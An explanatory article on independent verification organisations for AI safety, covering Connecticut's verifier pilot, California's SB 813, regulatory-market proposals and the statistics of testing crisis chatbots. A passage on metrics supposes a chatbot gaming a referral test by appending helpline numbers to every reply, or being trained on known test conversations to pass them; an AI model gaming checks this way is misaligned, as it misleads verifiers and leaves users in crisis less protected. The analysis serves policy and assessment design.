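# Independent Verification Organisations for AI: Pilot Programmes, Approval and Evaluation

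## What an independent verification organisation is

An independent verification organisation (IVO), or verifier, is an outside body that a government has approved to check whether artificial intelligence (AI) models or systems meet safety standards. Two American states wrote the term "independent verification organisation" into law in 2026. Connecticut will test verifiers in a pilot programme, and California will give the title to auditors who can show they know how to assess AI risk. Neither law had taken effect by December 2026, so the case for verifiers still rests on argument and experience from other industries.

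### One check, from application to finding

Four parties have a stake in verification. A government decides who may act as a verifier and can revoke that permission. The verifier examines AI models. The developer that builds a model, or the deployer that uses it in a product or service, asks for the examination and, in most versions of the idea, pays for it. The public bears the harm when a model fails, and a verifier's finding is of little use unless the public can rely on it.

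Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets out how these parties deal with each other. The following example is invented, but its steps come from the law.

Suppose a nonprofit of pharmacists and software testers wants to check chatbots for dangerous advice about medicines. It applies to Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection for approval. In its application, the nonprofit must identify the harm and the risk, and state how much of the risk may remain, what it will measure, what value the measurement must reach, and which data that value is based on. For example, it might propose no more than one dangerous answer in ten thousand test questions. It must also explain how it will judge whether a company follows industry best practice, how it will avoid conflicts of interest, who runs it, and what qualifications its staff have. The department then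 approves or rejects the nonprofit. It may approve at most five verifiers.

A company that sells a health chatbot can now come to the nonprofit, though section 47 doesn't require it to. The nonprofit tests the chatbot, looks into the company's practices, and compares the results with the target levels in its own application. If the chatbot falls short, the nonprofit can demand corrective action. If it reaches the targets, the company gets a verification, which is a finding that the model meets the standards for that risk. The verification covers only that risk, so a chatbot with a valid verification for its advice on medicines might still leak its users' health records.

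The nonprofit's work continues after the finding. If the company makes a material change, such as retraining the chatbot on new data or selling it to hospitals instead of consumers, the nonprofit has to reassess the model and, if necessary, suspend the verification. It also shares data and reports to the department each year. If a verified chatbot later causes the harm that the nonprofit claimed to prevent, and does so because of bad tests, the commissioner who heads the department may withdraw the nonprofit's approval.

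In this sequence, the state examines the verification organisation but does not have to examine the chatbot. The state's regular information about the organisation's performance comes from the organisation itself.

### Verification, audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. These words refer to different jobs, though lawmakers and advocates distinguish between them in different ways.

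An *evaluation* measures what a model does. Testers might spend a week trying to get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, then report how often they succeeded. Somebody still has to decide how much success is too much. A verifier makes that decision in advance by setting a target level, then says whether the model met it. A verification can be no better than the evaluation it relies on, and CDT call it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

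An *audit* compares an organisation's conduct with a rule. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how audits work under an Illinois bill, since enacted, on the largest AI developers. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. A developer with a dangerous model could pass such an audit if it had written, published and followed its safety plan as the law requires. A Connecticut verifier will also examine a company's practices, but must reach a finding about the risk that the model itself poses.

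*Certification* is a formal statement that a product, person or firm meets a standard, often with a seal attached. Verification is a kind of certification, and many people use the two words interchangeably. Verification in Connecticut's scheme may differ from other certification in that the verifier makes a separate finding for each risk and must revisit those findings when the model changes.

In *accreditation*, an authority confirms that a checker, such as a laboratory or an auditor, is competent to do a certain job. The government does this in an IVO scheme, although the laws use other words for it. Connecticut "approves" verifiers, California "designates" them, and a draft in Congress would "license" them.

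The name IVO does not always refer to the same job. Connecticut's section 47(a) defines an IVO by its task, which is "to assess the adherence of artificial intelligence models" to standards that reflect best practices for reducing risk and preventing harm. California defines an IVO by its qualifications in section 8898 of the Government Code. In the final text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an IVO is an AI auditor to whom the state has given that title for "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks" that a model or system poses.

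In Connecticut, then, the IVO title is tied to a product, the verification. In California, the title recognises the auditor's skill, and the law makes no provision for verified models. A Californian company could hire an IVO and receive an excellent report, but its model would gain no state-recognised status. Companies there are also free not to use IVOs, and an IVO does not have to audit legal compliance in order to register.

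The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, uses the term in a third way, likening IVOs to the accounting firms that check corporate books. It says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that an IVO needs access to a developer's internal systems to confirm that the company is obeying state law, which makes the IVO's work an audit in the sense given above.

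### From regulatory markets to IVOs

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, sketched a general scheme for licensed private regulators in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint from December 2019. Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal goals into technical requirements quickly enough (the technical deficit). Industry bodies can write those requirements, but they are unelected, and much of AI regulation consists of choices about values, such as how much discrimination in hiring or risk on the roads to tolerate (the democratic deficit).

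Under their remedy, the government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and requires every firm in the field to buy services from one of them. Firms can switch regulators. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcome risks losing its licence.

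Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would grant licences on the general principle that the company's testing must justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to make dangerous toxins more easily. With experience, the panel could turn this principle into specific metrics.

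Dean Ball adapted the scheme while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that develops AI policy. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts Hadfield and Clark's paper among his largest sources of inspiration, but his version is voluntary, and those who join are protected from certain lawsuits. He also has the private bodies write and publish the technical standards themselves, while a government commission checks that they are competent and independent but has no broad power to make rules. Legislators might set numerical targets later, when there is real data on harm.

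Hadfield and Clark argue that the government can legitimately hand regulation to private bodies because it keeps the power to set outcomes. With this second change, Ball gives up much of that power to allow more experimentation. He wants rival approaches to compete with one another and with existing law, and he expects AI to change how regulation is done so much that nobody can know today which approach is best. He may well be right about the technology, but his proposal still leaves a private body to decide, at least at first, what level of safety is enough.

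Ball also argues for overseeing the company rather than the model, because developers update their models almost weekly. Connecticut chose to verify models anyway, and its rule on material changes is an attempt to deal with these frequent updates.

California's legislature considered a voluntary version in 2025, Senate Bill 813. Private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, would certify AI models and applications, and certified products would be protected against lawsuits. The Attorney General would designate MROs for three years at a time. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and an early committee analysis, which criticised the definition of an MRO as circular. The bill defined an MRO as an entity designated as an MRO that did what the bill required of MROs. Seven organisations opposed the bill, including both the California Chamber of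 Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California. Fathom and 21 individuals supported it.

A rewrite of the bill then replaced the MRO with the IVO, which the California Legislature's *SB 813* described as a private entity, nonprofit, academic consortium or multistakeholder partnership designated by a new state commission. By June 2026 the draft had two tiers of standards, and IVOs had become what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. The version the governor approved on 9 September 2026 has neither the commission nor the tiers.

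Under the abandoned Californian wording, MROs were to certify compliance with standards based on best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. Connecticut's pilot covers those two harms in nearly the same words and adds data privacy harms and "other harms".

### Fathom's argument

Fathom did much to popularise the name IVO. The group was using it by the middle of 2025 in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, during the fight over a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws. Fathom was the California bill's sponsor, the Sacramento term for the outside group behind a measure. It also welcomed the Connecticut legislature's vote in May 2026 to pass a pilot championed by State Senator James Maroney. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies.

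Its case, which it also makes in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, comes down to three premises:

1. AI companies cannot credibly grade their own safety.
2. Governments lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, and the speed to keep them current.
3. Expert bodies that compete with one another can keep pace with the technology.

Fathom concludes that a government should set the safety outcomes and leave the measuring to a market of licensed experts, so that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate parties. As proof that this arrangement can work, Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products throughout the twentieth century.

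Hardly anyone disputes that AI developers should not grade their own work. Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 that would require developers like itself to use independent evaluators. Even the trade associations that opposed a companion bill on auditors agreed that reviewers should be independent and be held to professional standards.

The premise about government is weaker, partly because governments can also borrow expertise from elsewhere. TechNet, a technology trade group, told California's senators that state agencies already work through established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Also, an official who cannot write a good test for dangerous medical advice will have trouble recognising one in somebody else's application. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and they expect governments to develop the technical skill to judge the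 private regulators. Licensing verifiers may need fewer experts than direct regulation does, but it still needs some, and the early committee analysis in CalMatters reported doubts that the Attorney General's office had them.

Most of the problems concern competition. There are few competitors, since the trade associations called the existing AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". According to the same committee analysis, bodies that compete for clients also have a reason to lower their standards. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government hold quality fixed and let the regulators compete on everything else. Connecticut has adopted only part of this proposal. Each applicant there proposes its own acceptable level of risk, so two approved verifiers could offer different standards for the same harm. The verifier also drafts the standard it tests against, which in Fathom's argument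 is someone else's job. The department can refuse a lax application, but whether it does will depend on expertise that, according to the second premise, governments lack.

Fathom may also have an interest in the outcome. It told the California committee that probably only a handful of entities, including itself, could qualify as MROs. A coalition of opponents questioned whether anyone except the sponsor could. This is a reason to want evidence for the third premise from someone who does not hope to be a verifier, though it does not make the argument wrong.

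### Where matters stood in December 2026

The measures in the table below differ in what they require of companies. Illinois requires audits, and the draft in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, while the Connecticut and California measures require nothing of companies. Ohio's entry is the least certain. The Transparency Coalition's October survey of enacted laws doesn't list Ohio, but it also omits Connecticut, so the omission is weak evidence that Ohio has no such law.

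| Jurisdiction | Position | Latest account |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Pilot enacted; it starts in October 2027 | Connecticut General Assembly, 2026 |
| California | Senate Bill 813 enacted; the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs | GovBuddy, September 2026 |
| Virginia | House Bill 797 enacted; a legislative commission is to recommend a licensing law | Transparency Coalition, October 2026 |
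| Ohio | House Bill 628 proposes verifiers; no report of enactment | Transparency Coalition, October 2026 (no entry) |
| Illinois | Senate Bill 315 enacted; large developers must hire independent auditors every year | Transparency Coalition, October 2026 |
| Congress | Discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, with federally licensed IVOs | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2026 |

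## What makes a programme a pilot

A pilot is a programme of limited length and size that a government runs to evaluate it before making a lasting decision. Connecticut's verification scheme fits this definition because it ends on 31 March 2031, allows at most five verifiers, and requires the state to evaluate it and recommend legislation while it is still running.

Legislators use "pilot" more loosely than that. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the AI law in which the verification pilot first appeared, also sets up a "technology fellowship pilot program". The attorney general will work with a nonprofit to appoint one fellow, who will help the office learn about AI and advise it on legislation until June 2029. The programme is small and temporary, but the law doesn't require anyone to assess whether the fellowship was useful.

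### Studies, sandboxes and late starts

In a study, researchers look at what already exists. Public Act 26-15 requires one from the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, which must report by January 2027 on how AI is affecting the state's workforce. The institute will also help evaluate the verification pilot. Instead of running a pilot, Connecticut could have studied verification by interviewing auditors and reading other states' laws. That would probably have cost less, but it couldn't have shown whether companies would volunteer, or whether a consumer protection department can tell a good test from a bad one.

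A regulatory sandbox is harder to tell apart from a pilot, because it is also usually temporary and limited. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under lighter rules than the law normally imposes. Connecticut wants a sandbox as well as its verification pilot. According to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), the economic development commissioner must draw up a plan for the sandbox and recommend any necessary legislation by January 2028. The sandbox will offer companies regulatory relief for testing their products, whereas the verification pilot tests the verifiers and relaxes no rules.

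A permanent scheme can also start late without being a pilot. Public Act 26-15 limits personalised social media feeds for minors from January 2028, more than a year and a half after the legislature passed it. The delay gives platforms time to prepare. The limits then stay in force without another vote, whereas the verification pilot ends unless legislators vote to continue it.

### Dates and money

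The Connecticut General Assembly set section 47 to take effect on 1 October 2027. Until then, the Department of Consumer Protection may prepare but does not have to publish an application form or hire anyone. The department must finish its evaluation by 31 December 2028, and the university institute must report the results to legislators by 31 January 2029. The pilot then continues for another twenty-six months.

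The state will judge a pilot of three and a half years on its first fifteen months, and verifiers will be at work for only part of that time. If the department publishes its form on the first day, applicants take three months to complete it, and officials take another three to choose, the first verifiers would start in April 2028. They would have nine months to find clients, test models and learn whether the verified ones cause less harm. An annual report due a year after approval would arrive in April 2029, too late for the evaluation, though the commissioner can solve this by asking for reports earlier. Section 47 also sets no deadline for approving the first verifier, and any delay would leave less time to gather evidence.

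The long period after the evaluation is useful because it gives legislators their 2029 and 2030 sessions to decide what comes next, and companies won't lose their verifications in the meantime.

Section 47 requires the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the department must pay for it from its own budget. In April 2026, the Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated the department's cost as that of one temporary project manager, with a salary of $100,000 a year and $41,820 in benefits. The analysts included this cost from the financial year ending in June 2027, before the pilot was due to begin, so they may have expected a year of preparation.

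Three weeks earlier, the Office of Fiscal Analysis had estimated the cost of the committee's version of the bill. That version contained a safe harbour programme, which would shield companies from some legal liability if they met stated conditions. The office expected the department to need four new employees for that programme and some other AI enforcement. It also expected the department to pay a consultant about $500,000 to help set up the safe harbour and train the staff to evaluate applications. At the April rate, the pilot's project manager will cost about as much over three and a half years as that consultant would have cost in one year.

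The April estimate for the pilot includes no money for a consultant or training, although the department will have to judge applications that propose metrics and risk levels. It also includes nothing for the institute's evaluation, whereas the analysts expected the institute to spend between $200,000 and $500,000 on a consultant for the workforce study. When the pilot moved to its final bill, the Office of Fiscal Analysis gave it no separate figure, apparently because the analysts counted it among the bill's minor changes to earlier legislation. Keeping a project manager until March 2031 instead of June 2030 would still add nine months' pay, or about $106,000.

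### What applicants submit and what verifiers must do

The nonprofit in the earlier example supplied most of what an application needs. The full list, in the law's order, is:

1. The scope of the programme, with its harms and risks.
2. For each risk, the acceptable level, metrics and targets, plus a plan for checking that verified models keep meeting the targets. Where appropriate, the plan must describe how the applicant's methods fit with guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
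3. The evaluation and verification process, including the test for industry best practice.
4. Audit methods, procedures for monitoring, corrective action and suspension, policies on independence and transparency, and governance structure.
5. Staff qualifications.
6. Anything else the commissioner asks for.

An approved verifier must share data, report every year and reassess models after a material change. It must also set minimum standards for companies that seek verification, set procedures for suspending or revoking a verification, and require companies to take part in a way that is transparent to the public.

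Section 47 doesn't define transparency to the public, so a published list of verified models might be enough. The section also doesn't specify whether a company that fails verification must disclose the failure. If companies can fail in private, more of them will risk applying, but customers won't be able to tell a model that failed from one that nobody tested.

The framework is a voluntary check against safety standards that applicants propose and the state accepts or rejects. Fathom also describes it as voluntary, but incorrectly says the state sets the standards.

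The verifiers' job under section 47 doesn't include checking legal compliance. A chatbot could meet its verifier's targets for medical advice while its operator broke Connecticut's rules on AI companions. However, OLR and the fiscal analysts in places call the pilot a check on compliance with state AI laws, and Pluribus News described it in a similar way.

### Two versions in two weeks

Legislators added the pilot to both bills by amendment. On 21 April 2026 the Senate removed the safe harbour programme from Senate Bill 5, added the verification pilot, and passed the amended bill by 32 votes to 4. CT Mirror (2026) reported that some senators objected strongly because they thought the whole bill was too broad and complicated and feared it would hurt the state's competitiveness. The House passed the bill on 1 May, and it became Public Act 26-15.

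Four days after the House vote, legislators replaced the pilot with a new version in House Bill 5222. That bill had begun in February as the Department of Consumer Protection's list of changes to rules on subjects such as engineers, estate agents and donation bins. Its public hearing took place ten weeks before legislators added the pilot. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), records 145 votes in favour in the House and a 35–1 vote in the Senate, both on 5 May. Because the bill covered so many unrelated subjects, those votes are poor evidence of enthusiasm for verification. The bill became Public Act 26-100 on 19 May.

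| | Earlier version (Public Act 26-15, section 33) | Enacted version (Public Act 26-100, section 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Evaluation due | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| End | 30 June 2030 | 31 March 2031 |
| Time before the evaluation is due | 18 months | 15 months |
| Total length | 36 months | 42 months |
| Terms for each verifier | Memorandum of understanding with the department | Duties listed in the law |
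| Who receives verifiers' data | The department | The department |

Legislators moved the pilot's start and end dates but not the evaluation deadline, so the pilot will run longer but the state will evaluate a shorter part of it. Moving the deadline by the same three months as the start would have preserved the original eighteen months of evidence, but legislators would then have received the results well into their 2029 session.

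Losing the memorandum of understanding changes the department's role more. Under the earlier version, the department and each verifier would have signed a document defining the harms and risks the verifier covered and the minimum standards it applied to companies. The department could have used the negotiation to narrow a vague scope or tighten a weak test. Under section 47, the scope comes from the application and the verifier sets the minimum standards itself. The department can still reject an application, ask for more information, or revoke an approval later, but it can no longer write improvements into an agreement. However, a single project manager might have struggled to negotiate five such agreements, and common duties may make the verifiers easier to compare.

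House Bill 5222, the new version, still sends the verifiers' data to the department, as Senate Bill 5 did, although OLR's analyses of both bills name the attorney general as the recipient. The difference matters to companies because the attorney general enforces much of Connecticut's new AI legislation. Few would volunteer for a test if the results went straight to the office that might sue them. Section 47 only partly addresses this concern, because it doesn't prohibit the department from passing the data on.

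The redrafting also introduced a slip. Applicants must now explain how they judge a person "participating in an artificial intelligence model", whereas the earlier version more sensibly said "participating in such program".

### Who would volunteer?

The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) questions what companies would gain by taking part. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (8 May 2026), it accepted that voluntary verification has merit, but objected that the pilot provides no true safe harbour and that a company cannot use its verification as evidence when the attorney general or a state agency takes action against it. It also worried that the pilot "opens the door to future verification requirements". CBIA was discussing Senate Bill 5, but the provisions it criticised are the same in the enacted version.

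Its fear of a later mandate is reasonable, since a pilot exists to inform a lasting decision, which could be to make verification compulsory. But that would take a new law, and the association could use the pilot's results to oppose it. The complaint about value is harder to answer. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Duff, Delany Statement on House Passing AI Bill* (2026), Senator Maroney argued for Senate Bill 5 by saying that "you can both protect residents and promote innovation". That defends the bill as a whole but gives a company no reason to pay for verification.

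A stronger argument for the pilot is that nobody knows enough yet to write a good permanent law. According to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*, Connecticut was poised to become the first state with a third-party system for testing the safety of AI products. It therefore has no other state's results to learn from. A pilot can answer basic questions, such as whether competent bodies apply, what a verification costs, and how often a model changes so much that the verifier has to start again. Mistakes also do less harm in a pilot. A bad verifier in a small, temporary programme can mislead only a limited number of customers, whereas a permanent scheme would give verifiers and verified companies a lasting interest in defending it.

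A small voluntary pilot may attract only the safest firms, which would make verification look more effective than it is. For example, fifty companies might sell health chatbots. Ten are careful, and their chatbots give one dangerous answer in every ten thousand. The other forty are careless, and their chatbots give ten. Only the careful companies join the pilot, and they pass without changing their products. An evaluator who compares the two groups will find that verified chatbots give dangerous answers 90% less often, although verification hasn't prevented any.

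The modest benefits of Connecticut's pilot make it more likely that mostly careful companies will join. For a careful company, verification costs little more than the verifier's fee. A careless company must also pay to repair its product, so it needs a larger benefit to join. This effect is partly offset because a verification can serve as evidence in certain private lawsuits, which is worth most to a company that expects to be sued. But if CBIA is right that this evidence is worth little, most participants will be careful companies.

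Even if only careful companies volunteer, the state could still learn from the pilot how much a verifier's tests cost and whether the verifier can carry them out. The verifier could also record each model's score on its first test, what the company then repaired, and the model's score afterwards. These records would show improvements within a company, which a comparison between volunteers and other companies cannot do. The commissioner can already require them, because section 47 lets the commissioner prescribe how verifiers share data.

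Public Act 26-100 sets out a better design for an unrelated pilot on fire inspections of residential buildings. At least three municipalities must take part, including two with populations of 100,000 or more and one smaller. The state fire marshal will use two years of records, where they exist, to establish how many inspections each municipality carried out before the pilot. A working group will then compare the results with the earlier figures and, where practicable, with similar municipalities outside the pilot. These municipalities also volunteer, so the problem remains, but the design makes it visible. The verification pilot has a maximum number of verifiers but no minimum, and section 47 doesn't require anyone to measure how companies performed beforehand.

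### Singapore's pilot without verdicts

Who volunteered mattered less in Singapore's pilot, because its purpose was to learn how to test AI applications rather than whether testing makes them safer. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit it had set up. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI in real products and services with 16 specialist testing firms. The government didn't approve the testers as verifiers, and applications that did well gained no legal status.

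In findings published in May 2025, the organisers advised testers to work out which risks matter in the setting where people will use the application, and to check intermediate steps as well as the final output. Human graders can't keep up with the volume of answers, so the organisers recommended using AI models, but only if the grading is carefully designed and people check it. They also found that nobody had the right test data to hand, so testers had to put a good deal of effort into creating realistic and hostile test cases for each application.

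Singapore's pilot went from launch to published findings in about four months, less time than Connecticut may need to approve its first verifier. In July 2025 the two bodies followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which again brings deployers and testers together. They also drafted a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models.

Connecticut requires applicants to name their metrics, their target levels and the data behind them before they have any clients in the pilot. If Singapore's experience with test data is typical, some of those choices will turn out to be wrong once testing begins, and section 47 has no procedure for amending an approved application.

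## What a verifier checks: acceptable risk, metrics and targets

A verifier checks whether an AI model keeps a particular risk below a stated level. The Connecticut General Assembly set no such level and left each applicant to propose one.

### From a risk to a number

In an application, the acceptable level is the amount of a risk that may remain after safeguards, the metric is what the verifier measures, and the target level is the value the measurement must reach. The table works through these and the other steps using an invented example of a verifier that tests whether a chatbot refers users in crisis to help.

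| Step | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Harm | A suicidal user gets no help and is injured or dies |
| Risk | The chatbot fails to refer a user in crisis to a helpline or emergency service |
| Acceptable level | The chatbot misses users in crisis no more often than a trained helpline volunteer would |
| Metric | The share of test conversations with a user in crisis in which the chatbot makes no referral |
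| Target level | At most 1% |
| Data source | Clinicians' ratings of how volunteers handled the same conversations |
| Checks over time | New test conversations every three months and after any material change |

The acceptable level of risk is a judgement about how much people should have to bear, and the target turns that judgement into a number that a tester can check. The target may not match the judgement. If volunteers actually miss only one person in a thousand, a 1% target allows ten times as many misses as it should. A percentage also doesn't show how many people are affected. A chatbot that has 100,000 conversations a year with users in crisis could fail in 1,000 of them and still meet the 1% target.

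Under section 47, the metrics must help to show whether the acceptable levels of risk "produce beneficial outcomes". A referral may not lead to such an outcome, because the user may ignore it. The verifier could count how many referred users contacted the helpline, but it would have to collect sensitive data about them, and the pilot also aims to prevent data privacy harms.

The referral metric is easy to game as well. A chatbot that ended every reply with a helpline number would always pass the test, but its users would soon stop noticing the number. A sensible applicant would add a second metric, such as how often the chatbot refers people who aren't in crisis.

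### Who should decide how much harm is acceptable?

The argument for letting applicants propose the standard is that experts can revise it faster than legislators can amend a statute. For example, testers who find that a chatbot misses teenagers' slang for self-harm can write new test conversations within days. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop in Paris, adds that competition between verifiers should improve the tests. It argues that current evaluations mostly cover harms that people already know about and know how to measure.

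Connecticut's pilot may lose some of this speed without a procedure for amending approved applications. A verifier could probably add test conversations without asking for permission, but it is unclear whether it could change a target.

The case against letting a private body set the target is that choosing 1% instead of 0.1% means deciding how many people in crisis may go without help. Clinicians can estimate how often a volunteer misses someone in crisis, but that expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how often a company's product may do so, and the people who bear the risk have no vote in a private body. Connecticut's department can reject a lax proposal, but section 47 contains no criteria for an acceptable level.

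Connecticut's arrangement is still more independent than common industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes a process in which developers themselves judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based partly on where they will deploy the model.

In the same act, the Connecticut General Assembly limited hemp products to 0.3% THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Accredited laboratories measure the THC but don't decide how much is acceptable. Legislators could set this limit because chemists agree on how to measure THC. There is no such agreement about AI, where CDT finds little consensus even on which risks matter most and how they might arise. A limit for crisis chatbots written into law in 2026 would have been a guess. The pilot instead allows up to five verifiers to make different guesses, which is useful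 only if someone can compare them.

Comparing verifiers' targets would currently be difficult because each verifier may define success differently. One might count a conversation as a success if the chatbot mentions a helpline at any point, and set a maximum failure rate of 1%. Another might require a referral in the first reply after a sign of crisis, and set a maximum of 2%. The second verifier's chatbots could easily be safer despite the looser target. The commissioner can reduce this problem by requiring all applicants that cover the same risk to report one common metric alongside their own.

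### What 300 conversations can show

Suppose the verifier runs 300 independent test conversations, and the chatbot refers the user to help in all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, because a chatbot that rarely fails can pass all 300 tests by luck.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 conversations is (1 − *p*)^300. For a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

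(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

The verifier can therefore report an upper bound of about 1%, which just meets the target. The "rule of three" gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of conversations, an approximation that applies when a test finds no failures.

A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would still fail at least one of the 300 conversations, and so fail the test, 78% of the time. The verifier could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 conversations to keep the upper bound at 1%.

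It could instead pass any chatbot whose observed failure rate is at most 1%, which allows three failures in 300, but a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass that test about 15% of the time. "At most 1% failures" can mean either rule, so an application should specify which one the verifier will use. It should also limit retakes, because a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 40% chance of getting through at least one of ten separate 300-conversation tests with no failures.

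All these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. The 300 conversations might all be short and in English, with the user mentioning suicide directly, while real users may write in Spanish or hint at it after two hours of talk about something else. Fathom reports that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of turns. If one in ten real crisis conversations is long, and the chatbot fails 30% of the long ones, its overall failure rate is at least 3%, three times the target. A test made up only of short conversations would miss those failures.

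Spreading the same 300 conversations over ten kinds leaves only 30 of each, and even if all 30 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for that kind is 9.5%. Bringing each bound down to 1% would take about 3,000 conversations in total, and the verifier would still know nothing about kinds it hadn't thought of. Rewording the same scripts adds little evidence. Thirty scripts in ten versions each make 300 conversations, but if the chatbot mishandles one version of a script, it will probably mishandle the other nine, so the evidence is closer to that from 30 conversations.

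### When the model changes

The clean result applies only to the version of the chatbot that the verifier tested. Suppose the company then retrains it on customer service chats to make it friendlier. The new version may refer users just as reliably, or it may have learned to cheer them up instead. The old test gives some reason for optimism, but the verifier can't apply the 1% bound to the new version without assuming that the retraining made little difference to crisis conversations. Checking that assumption requires a new test.

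A material change, which triggers reassessment, can also occur without any change to the model. For example, a company may start offering its chatbot to secondary schools without changing the code, but the new users will ask for help in different ways.

The law doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material, so each verifier will have to decide. It also requires suspension only "if necessary", so a company may keep its verification while the verifier runs new tests. A cautious verifier would suspend a crisis chatbot's verification before running those tests.

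Chatbots that run on another company's model present a further gap. The duty to reassess applies when a participant in the programme makes the change, so if the model's developer isn't a participant, its update could alter the chatbot without triggering a reassessment. Verifiers can close this gap through their own minimum standards, for example by requiring companies to report such updates or to stay on a fixed version of the model.

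Frequent reassessment is expensive. A company that updated its chatbot every week would need 15,600 new test conversations a year, at 300 per update. Reusing old conversations would be cheaper, but a company that has seen them can train the chatbot to pass them. If the verifier keeps its conversations secret, it could run a short test after minor updates and the full test after larger changes.

### Outcomes, procedures and borrowed standards

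Besides testing the chatbot, a verifier can check whether the company follows its own procedures. It might read the company's crisis policy, ask whether staff reviewed worrying conversations on schedule, and look for records of the tests that engineers should run before each update. As with the Illinois audits, a company could do well on all of these checks while its chatbot failed one user in ten. Fathom makes this criticism of traditional regulation, and a speaker at its workshop argued that evaluators should care only about impact.

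A verifier has to rely partly on a company's procedures when it assesses safeguards against rare disasters such as engineered pandemics, because it can't test those safeguards by counting disasters. Procedures also matter between tests, when somebody at the company has to notice a complaint and act on it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework in which assessors interview the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, then use a rubric to rate both the process they followed and the quality of the results. Section 47 also requires both, because applicants must explain how they judge industry best practice. But a verifier can't rely on paperwork alone, since the commissioner may revoke its approval if it fails to verify against its metrics and target levels.

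A documented safeguard can also have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's disclosures, reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, or automated filter, for chemical and biological risks. A verifier that only confirmed that the classifier existed would have missed the gap too.

Besides the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), section 47 names the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as sources of guidance for applicants' methods. Most of what these bodies publish on AI is about procedures.

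NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A verifier could follow its advice on documenting tests, metrics and uncertainty, and could use NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI as a checklist of risks. The framework explicitly lets others decide how much risk to tolerate.

ISO's main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including risk assessments and internal audits. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate doesn't show how often a chatbot fails. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful to verifiers because it applies to testing laboratories. It requires these laboratories to validate their methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Connecticut already requires it of laboratories that test hemp, but section 47 doesn't require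 it of AI verifiers.

A verifier could use IEEE 7001, which defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, or IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. Neither standard gives an acceptable failure rate for conversations with people in crisis, so the applicant still has to supply one.

### What current evaluations can establish

A single success in an evaluation proves that a model can do something, but showing that it can't is much harder. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based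 partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

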